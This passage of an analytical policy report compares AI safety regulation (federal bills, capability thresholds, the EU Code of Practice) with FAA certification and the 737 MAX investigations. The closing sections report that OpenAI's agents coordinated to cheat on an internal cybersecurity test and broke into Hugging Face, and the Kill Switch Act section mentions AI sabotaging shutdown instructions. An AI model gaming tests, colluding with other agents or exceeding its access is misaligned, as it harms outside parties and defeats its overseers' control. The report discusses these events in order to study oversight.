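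The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by mid-November. The main dispute is over state law. The introduced version would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws kept until their federal replacements were ready.

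On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help to build new models. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version will have better odds in Congress when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

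The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Their operators would have to keep the technical ability to slow or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Triggers include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the response would have to fit the danger, so an order might begin by disabling one capability, and that officials could inspect the company's premises to check compliance. Penalties would reach $20 million a day.

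The Kill Switch Act may not cover the kind of event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to outside users, while the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover development and internal use. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted a vote before the outgoing Congress ended on 3 January.

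| Instrument | Who it covers | What they must do or file | Outside checks and penalties | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties for systemic risk | Documentation, risk assessment, testing, incident reports | Commission can demand records and evaluate models; fines up to 3% of annual sales | No, but the Commission can order withdrawal |
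| California SB 53, in force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework, model reports, risk summaries | No required audit; up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published framework, incident reports | State oversight office; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
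| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Published framework | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Developers that seek certification | Evidence for a private certifier | Certifiers designated by the attorney general; loss of the legal defence | No, certification is optional |
| California AB 1405, 2025 text | AI auditors | Enrolment with the state | Public can report misconduct | No |
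| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, board committee | Outside auditor; no legal penalty | No |
| FRONTIER Act, bill as introduced | Three tiers of developer above 10²⁶ operations | Registration, framework, model reports | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the top tier; $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | No, but the commerce secretary can suspend a model |
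| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Operators of systems above $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue | Shutdown capability, incident reports | Federal audits and inspections; up to $20 million a day | No, but Homeland Security can order a shutdown |

### Why a framework duty differs from a certificate

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to add safeguards if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack on its own in half of its test runs. The new model succeeds in 45 percent of them, and the developer publishes the result and releases the model. Because the developer followed its framework, the attorney general would have little to object to under SB 53, even if most experts would have set the threshold at 20 percent. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its policy would also pass it.

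An airliner's approval has to wait if the person judging whether it meets the requirements is unsure, but under a framework law a developer can sell a model unless an official finds a reason to intervene and can defend it in court. This default matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in AI testing.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but the law did not require the company to keep that pledge. A large developer that makes a material change to the framework it publishes under SB 53 must post the new version and explain the change within 30 days, but the state cannot block it.

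The FRONTIER Act contains one sentence that resembles a licensing requirement. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. But the government would learn nothing about the model from this statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people.

The bill's licensed verifiers would have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows its own policy. Like the members of Boeing's ODA unit, they would make safety judgements under a government licence. A verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which improves on Boeing's arrangement, where some unit members could reach the FAA only through company management. But a verifier would have much less power than a unit member. It would recommend corrective action,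 and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The model could stay in use throughout unless the risk were imminent.

Framework laws are still useful because they make a broken promise a possible violation and give auditors a text to check against. A certificate doesn't prove that an aircraft is safe, as the MAX showed, but the manufacturer needs the regulator's agreement to get one, so at that point it has a reason to answer the regulator's questions.

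### An approval scheme modelled on the FAA

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for frontier AI, under which a company may not market a product, and in some cases may not develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on safety experiments. He draws partly on the FAA's type certification. The scheme would apply only to the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model after release.

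The first gate, approval to train a model, goes beyond what most people mean when they ask for an FAA for AI. It would also cover the testing period, which the EU's rules may miss. The approval could carry conditions on containment but could not ensure that the containment worked, just as an experimental certificate cannot ensure that a prototype won't crash.

Salvador himself identifies five difficulties. Companies might deploy models without permission. The regulator would need to specify what makes a model ready for deployment, have experiments reliable enough to show it, screen out harmless models early, and keep the cost of the process down. Specifying readiness and testing for it reliably seem the most serious difficulties. An approval process without agreed criteria gives officials wide discretion, and the export controls of June showed how that can look to a developer. OpenAI said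 at the time that such a government access process should not become the long-term default.

Another objection is that a legal minimum becomes the level everyone aims for. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, made this point against the Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He warned of a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's requirements instead of competing to exceed them. Boeing's engineers satisfied the rules while leaving MCAS dangerous, which gives the argument some force. But it assumes that developers would otherwise compete on safety, and Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge suggests that competition can also lead them to weaken their safety commitments.

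It is also unclear what the regulator would be approving. An airliner has a defined design, but a developer can change a model's behaviour with further training, or give it new tools without changing the model. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by requiring a new report after a "substantial modification", a term it leaves the Under Secretary to define. An approval scheme would also have to define which changes require a new approval, and setting that threshold too high or too low would matter much more.

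An AI regulator would probably be as short of specialists as the FAA has been, and would rely on developers' own staff or private evaluators for much of the testing. An approval scheme for AI could therefore easily reproduce the arrangement that failed with the 737 MAX. This risk is a stronger reason to decide early which findings the regulator must make itself than to have no approval scheme at all, because a regulator that delegates too much can take work back, as the FAA did with Boeing's final inspections.

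### Voluntary standards in negligence law

Defenders of voluntary frameworks argue that negligence law can give the frameworks legal weight without a regulator. In the US, a person can recover damages from someone whose failure to take reasonable care harmed them, and courts accept industry practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If most leading developers test for cyberattack capability before release, a developer that skips the test will struggle to justify that decision to a jury. Many courts also admit a company's internal policies as evidence.

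The argument is correct but incomplete. Hugging Face, for example, could plausibly have brought such a claim against OpenAI, because it suffered an identifiable intrusion and OpenAI accepted that its agents were probably responsible. A lawsuit would have let Hugging Face demand internal documents about how OpenAI contained the test. Courts can also require more care than is customary in an industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them. A weak framework would therefore not necessarily protect a developer just because its rivals' frameworks were equally weak.

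But negligence law applied to Boeing too. The company knew that it could face enormous claims if a 737 crashed, but that did not lead it to fix MCAS in time. In 2021 it accepted liability to compensate the families of those who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. A type certificate and the threat of lawsuits were not enough together, so it's hard to see why the threat of lawsuits alone should be enough for AI.

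Lawsuits also come after the harm, and require a victim who can trace it to the developer. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, the developer can argue that the attacker caused the damage, not the model. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker still for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Some members of Congress evidently think current law leaves gaps. Crowell & Moring lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create specific rights to sue over hacking by AI agents.

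Other proposals would reduce the pressure from lawsuits. SB 813 as introduced offered certified developers a legal defence. The FRONTIER Act would give its licensed verifiers immunity from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The case for immunity is that few firms would take the work if one missed risk could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence, so deterring carelessness would depend on how closely the Under Secretary supervised verifiers.

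Negligence law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a plaintiff can quote a precise commitment more easily than a vague one. If frameworks were entirely voluntary, a cautious company lawyer might advise publishing as little as possible. A law that requires every large developer to publish a framework with minimum contents limits how little they can publish, so negligence law works better alongside regulation than as a substitute for it.

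## How hazards are defined before a safety claim is tested

Before a regulator can approve a product, someone has to decide what counts as unsafe. For airliners, section 25.1309 of the FAA's design rules requires more severe failures to be less likely. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is the capability threshold, which usually describes what a model can do but not how that ability would lead to harm or how often such harm would be tolerable.

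### How aviation grades a failure

The rule uses terms such as "extremely improbable". The numbers come from an advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment early in the design. They list what the aircraft and each of its systems are supposed to do, such as tilting the stabilizer to keep the aircraft level. Then they ask how each function could fail. The stabilizer might stick, move too far, or move without a command from the pilots. The engineers judge what each failure would do to the aircraft, the crew and the passengers, and place it in one of five severity categories. The category determines how rare the failure must be.

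| Category | Typical effect | Required rarity | Chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | May be "probable" | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | "Remote" | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | "Extremely remote" | About 1 in 10 million or less |
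| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

These figures are averages, and the FAA treats them as orders of magnitude. A calculated risk up to three times the hazardous or catastrophic figure can still pass. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen to any aircraft of that type during its working life.

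Nobody can fly a new design for a billion hours before approving it, so engineers calculate the chance of a catastrophe from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent failures. The first is present but unnoticed one thousandth of the time, and the second occurs once in a million flight hours. The chance of both together is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion per flight hour. The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so one very reliable part is not enough.

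Getting the right number isn't enough either, because the FAA calls the figures guidelines and expects manufacturers to justify the assumptions and data behind a calculation. It doesn't ask for numerical estimates of human error, which it considers infeasible. If safety depends on the pilots, the manufacturer has to verify that the warnings will appear, that the crew will recognize them, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act in time.

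### How Boeing graded MCAS

Boeing assessed the MAX under an older circular, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), which also required worse failures to be rarer. For normal flight, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The rating covered stabilizer movement up to the software's limit. The FAA's scale allows a major failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

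The rating also reduced the amount of analysis. HeraldNet, a local news site in Washington state, reported that Boeing left two detailed studies of MCAS out of the safety assessment it sent to the FAA because of the rating. These were a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what happens when each part fails. Either could have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

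Boeing justified the "major" rating by assuming that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the controls growing heavier, and would correct the problem immediately. It also assumed that if the stabilizer kept moving, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing based these assumptions on FAA guidance and used them for all its models.

To check the rating, Boeing's engineers made the stabilizer in a simulator move as MCAS would, and pilots responded. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that would trigger MCAS, so the test pilots faced none of the sensor's other effects. These included alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The crews on both accident flights had to deal with all of these at once.

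Three airline crews faced the fault, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air flight before the first crash, the captain switched off the electric trim after several activations. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and flew on using manual trim. The crew of Lion Air 610 kept countering MCAS with their trim switches until they lost control. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the flight data suggest that they later switched it back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. Three flights are a small sample, but they show that trained pilots could fail to respond as Boeing had assumed.

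The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel that included foreign regulators, also questioned the reaction times. JATR (2019) pointed out that a test pilot knows which failure is coming, while an airline pilot on an ordinary flight expects none. The FAA's three-second assumption dates from an era when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and the panel could not tell what evidence supported the current guidance. It cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to react than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

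### The change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The redesign of March 2016 made the pilots' reaction time matter more. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, according to JATR. At that rate, a single activation under the original limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped after about two seconds even if the pilots did nothing. Under the new limit of 2.5 degrees, it could run for about nine seconds. The stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees before a pilot who took four seconds to react, and the full 2.5 degrees before one who took ten.

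According to the NTSB, Boeing based its conclusion that the redesign had not raised the risk on pilots' evaluations in a motion simulator. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still did not describe how MCAS now worked at low speed. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the FAA of the changes many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the wider operating range, but these were a poor substitute for revising the assessment, where a reviewer could have compared the new limit with the old rating.

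Boeing's staff had written down much of what would later go wrong, in documents that the committee obtained:

- A design record from July 2015, when the limit was still 0.6 degrees, repeated the "catastrophic" result of the 2012 simulator test.
- In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In June 2016 an employee assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty. It didn't shut down in either accident.
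- That same month an engineer wrote that repeated activation was probably not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

Boeing also had a safer design available. An earlier version of MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

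JATR also found a problem in Boeing's arithmetic. Boeing had rated one MCAS failure as "hazardous", so it had to show that the chance of that failure was no more than about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. To reach that figure, it multiplied the system's failure rate by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of flight conditions. The system itself could therefore fail about once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The panel objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from flight-test guidance, where it was meant to help select test cases.

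Boeing misused the defined hazard categories, but having them made its mistakes easier to find afterwards. Boeing had recorded a rating, the assumptions about pilots behind it, and the tests that supported those assumptions. Six months after the second crash, the NTSB could therefore identify that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly but had not tested that response alongside the other alerts. Because other manufacturers had worked from the same guidance, the board could also ask the FAA to have them check their airliners for the same error.

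Written hazard categories help only if somebody reads them critically. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed MCAS and found gaps in what Boeing had told it, but its draft report identified no breach of the rules. The public did not learn how Boeing had rated MCAS until people had died and officials had obtained the documents.

### What a capability threshold defines

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. *Path to Astra* records that OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level on 1 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to limit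 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

A hazard in aviation's sense would be more specific, such as a criminal group getting past the model's refusals, using it to find a flaw in a hospital network and shutting down emergency care. An engineer could then ask how many people might die, which safeguards would have to fail and how likely each failure was. OpenAI's definition of Critical covers an ability that could contribute to this attack and many others, but it doesn't describe the steps of any of them.

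OpenAI's framework specifies severity to some extent. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and sketches how each ability could lead to such harm. But it doesn't specify how often severe harm would be tolerable, and calls only for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The threshold for severe harm is also very high. An attack that killed 50 people would be catastrophic on the FAA's scale but fall far short of OpenAI's definition.

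Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are closer to scenarios, because they specify who the model would be helping. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers help to more capable groups in making new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic set both thresholds, and neither specifies how many such people or groups are likely to try, how often the model's safeguards might fail, or what chance of success would be too high.

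Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows how much depends on where a developer sets a threshold. The company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not reached CB-2. These judgements are compatible because a model can help with known methods without being much use in creating something new. An outsider who suspected that the threshold was too lenient would need to see the tests and the reasoning behind them. A threshold alone gives much less to check than Boeing's "major" rating, which came with a numerical target and stated assumptions about the pilots.

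Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) started with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to scenarios that could produce them, which resembles the first steps of a hazard assessment. But its threshold depended on whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario, and it set no maximum frequency for that scenario.

### The evidence that decides a crossing

For both companies, the main evidence is what a model does in tests and how experts interpret the results. Success shows that a model has an ability, at least under the test conditions, but failure may reflect a real limit, a badly designed test or a lack of suitable tools. OpenAI faced this kind of uncertainty over Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model would reach Critical, and it paused internal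 work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.

OpenAI's practice was better than Boeing's because it treated an unresolved doubt as a reason for more caution. Boeing kept the "major" rating even though its own records contained a "catastrophic" result.

Outside assessment helps less than it might because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They recommend that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings remain valid, because a change to a model or its surrounding software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. The FAA similarly expects manufacturers to update a functional hazard assessment as the design develops. Boeing's failure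 to revise its documents after the MCAS redesign shows why such updates are needed.

### The safety engineers' criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, has argued since at least 2023 that AI developers use the vocabulary of safety without its methods. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she proposes assessing an AI system within an operational design domain, the defined conditions in which it is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a developer might claim that a car is safe on motorways in dry weather. A claim limited in this way can be tested, and the owner can stop using the system outside those conditions.

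In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that a risk threshold expresses how much harm a society is willing to accept, so the society should set it through democratic deliberation. They say AI companies have taken over that decision and replaced established safety methods with poorly defined alternatives.

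Özcan writes in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its potential harm. She finds that AI developers look for a loosely defined condition and may then take a loosely defined action. Her description of AI oversight as mostly voluntary is out of date for Europe, where the European Commission can now enforce binding duties, though these don't include a common level of acceptable risk.

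AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) explains that leaving out the sequence of events can distort a risk estimate. A developer may underestimate how likely an attack is by ignoring the attacker's incentives, or overestimate the damage, or how soon it could happen, by ignoring the practical obstacles. The article suggests borrowing from a cybersecurity method that assesses the attacker and the defences separately. For CB-1, this would mean recording how many people might seek such weapons, what they could already do, and how well the safeguards would resist them.

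This criticism is strongest as an argument for written assumptions. If a developer records the assumption that a filter will stop nearly all attempts to get dangerous instructions, later attempts can show that the assumption was wrong. An investigator has less to test if the developer states only that the safeguards are sufficient.

### The reply from the developers' side

Defenders of capability thresholds reply that a general-purpose model has neither a fixed function nor a known failure rate. An airliner's stabilizer has only a few functions, and engineers have decades of data on the parts that move it. A single AI model may write software, answer medical questions and control other programs, and customers find uses that its developer never planned. It is unclear where to begin a functional hazard assessment if nobody can list the model's functions.

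Aviation's methods for assuring software are also hard to apply here. The main standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace the most safety-critical software from each requirement to the code and tests, and in the other direction. Code that serves no requirement is a defect even if it works. Drawing on work by European aviation regulators, Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that a developer's requirements do not map onto identifiable parts of a neural network in this way. He concludes that the standard can't be applied to the model itself, but that the documents governing a model could still state how to check each claim and when it expires. Zietsman is promoting his own framework for such documents, but the suggestion is sensible, and a capability threshold would be an obvious place to try it.

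Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI defend the current approach in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They agree that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. But they argue that nobody can yet estimate this reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

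Attackers make the estimates even harder. The billion-to-one calculation for an aircraft works because the two failures are independent, and Boeing's engineers had no reason to expect that a sensor would be more likely to fail at the worst moment. An attacker can look for a way past a model's first safeguard, then keep trying the second. Multiplying the two safeguards' average failure rates could therefore make the system look much safer than it is.

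These are good reasons to distrust a figure like one in a billion for an AI model, but much weaker reasons to leave out the scenarios. Aviation certification doesn't require a probability where none can be obtained. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from the severity-and-rarity test because too many factors affect an evacuation to determine the probability. It requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For complex systems that engineers can't test exhaustively, the FAA accepts disciplined development methods, with more rigour where a malfunction would be more serious.

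An AI developer could similarly describe the main routes to harm, grade the outcomes by severity, and require stronger evidence and safeguards for the worse ones, without claiming to know how often each occurs. It would miss some routes, especially if the model's uses keep changing, but several of the most important ones are already familiar. For example, a developer that tests agents on cyberattacks could list "the agent attacks a real company during a test" as a hazard, record which controls are supposed to prevent it, and check those controls under realistic conditions.

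### How far the EU's risk tiers go

The EU's Code of Practice includes several of these steps. Companies that sign it have to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They develop scenarios for how each risk could arise, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimates may be qualitative, so companies don't have to give figures that nobody can support.

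The company must also define measurable tiers for each risk. These must be based on the model's capabilities, though the company may add the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The company must justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. The Commission's AI Office receives this framework, so an official can examine the reasoning before an accident as well as after one.

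The Code thus supplies much of what a bare capability threshold lacks: a route to harm, some account of severity and a written argument for accepting the risk. But it does not set a common scale. The FAA requires "hazardous" failures to be equally rare for every manufacturer that applies to it. Under the Code, two developers could put models of similar ability in different tiers and accept different levels of risk, each with a plausible justification. The AI Office could compare those justifications and ask the companies to explain the differences, but it has no agreed figure, like aviation's one in a billion, for judging their answers.

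## Who investigates when something goes wrong

An accident shows whether engineers identified the right hazards and graded them correctly. In aviation, a government body with legal powers investigates. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI itself chose the outside investigators and set the limits of their work.

### How an air accident investigation works

US rules (49 CFR Part 830) require an aircraft's operator, usually an airline, to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. The operator must also immediately report some events even if nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls.

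The operator must also preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody. Until then, people may disturb the wreckage only to free those trapped in it, protect the public or prevent further damage. The most useful evidence often comes from two recorders, one that stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and another that stores cockpit sounds. Divers recovered Lion Air 610's data recorder from the Java Sea three days after the crash. Within another week, the FAA knew enough about the false sensor readings to publish its notice to pilots.

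The NTSB then invites organizations with relevant expertise to join the investigation as "parties". The FAA takes part by law. If the aircraft is a Boeing, the company's engineers usually help to interpret the data and examine the parts, because nobody else knows the design as well. This creates the same conflict of interest as delegated certification, so an NTSB investigator directs the parties and can remove them. The parties may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose findings, but they take no part in the board's analysis. Victims' families can't be parties, so a manufacturer sees much of the evidence before the families, who are the people most likely to sue it.

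After a major accident, the National Transportation Safety Board releases its factual evidence, and its members vote on the probable cause. They also issue recommendations, often to the FAA. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to each recommendation sent to the department and give reasons for any refusal, but the law doesn't require the department to comply.

For accidents abroad, countries follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of standards adopted by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. Indonesia and Ethiopia therefore led the investigations of the two MAX crashes, and the NTSB took part in both. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the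 NTSB objected that it included too little about the crew's performance.

### Why the board is separate from the regulator and the courts

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1974 Congress made the board fully independent, reasoning that an investigator may have to criticize the government's own transport agencies. If the FAA had investigated the MAX, for example, it would have had to judge its own decisions about MCAS.

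Congress also barred any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)). In its regulations, the board interprets this as covering its conclusions, including the probable cause, but not its investigators' factual reports. A family suing Boeing can still use the recorder data, but needs its own experts to explain what the data mean.

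The drawback of this rule is that a jury never hears the conclusion of the people who studied the accident most closely. But it also gives a manufacturer less reason to treat the investigation as the start of a lawsuit, and the board can name a cause without deciding who was legally at fault. Annex 13 similarly makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability.

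### The FAA's estimate between the two crashes

The 737 MAX also shows that an investigation can achieve little if the regulator misjudges the evidence. In December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated in a risk assessment that without a correction to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its working life. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later made the assessment public.

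The FAA based the figure on an assumed future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, when only about 350 were in service. It also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to the fault, now that the agency had notified pilots.

A rough calculation shows why the FAA might have thought it could wait. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flew for the 19 weeks between the two crashes, which is about 130 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash in that time was a little over 1 percent.

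Even that risk far exceeded the FAA's own standard. If an airliner flies about 3,000 hours a year, one crash in 9,600 aircraft-years is one in roughly 29 million flight hours, about 35 times the one-in-a-billion limit for a catastrophic failure. The assumption about crews was also optimistic. Only two crews had faced the fault by then, and one had crashed. Neither had known about MCAS, so the FAA could reasonably expect its notice to help, but it had little evidence that the notice would raise the success rate to 99 percent. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had the notice and still lost control.

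The recorder had reached investigators quickly, and Indonesia had published a preliminary report within a month. The FAA also had a figure showing the design was unacceptable in the long run. An investigation board for AI could produce equally good evidence and still fail to prevent a second disaster if the people with power over the model decided the risk was tolerable for a few more months.

### Recommendations that the FAA can refuse

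In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. A year later the NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airliners, and for not acting on earlier recommendations to move the helicopters. The board sent the FAA 33 recommendations. In September 2026 it called the FAA's responses to 11 of them "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

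The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft and can warn pilots of a collision. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had not agreed to require it. Its head, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could act alone but would prefer direction from Congress. Congress had not settled the matter. One bill had passed the Senate unanimously but fallen one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. The House had passed a different bill by 396 to 10.

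The FAA's position may be reasonable, since a regulator, unlike an investigator, has to consider the cost of new equipment. The FAA had also issued a directive to keep airliners and helicopters apart and had begun to review helicopter routes in other cities. But the board's power to grade the FAA's answers publicly matters a good deal, because it lets victims' families and members of Congress see which recommendation the FAA has not accepted and press for it specifically.

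### Who found and disclosed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents coordinated to cheat on an internal cybersecurity test they were supposed to work on separately, and broke into Hugging Face's systems in the process. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

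In that statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but that Hugging Face was already containing the breach and reconstructing what had happened when the two companies made contact. According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a presentation OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, OpenAI discovered it was behind the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of OpenAI's credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the agents' first misconduct and that discovery, and that Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI.

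Hugging Face called the police, who investigate whether someone committed a crime, whereas an airline would have had to call one agency responsible for finding the cause. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, write that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, the people who did examine the incident had OpenAI's consent.

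### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its account of what the models had done on the two companies' networks. It also asked two nonprofit research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. The three researchers who did the study published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

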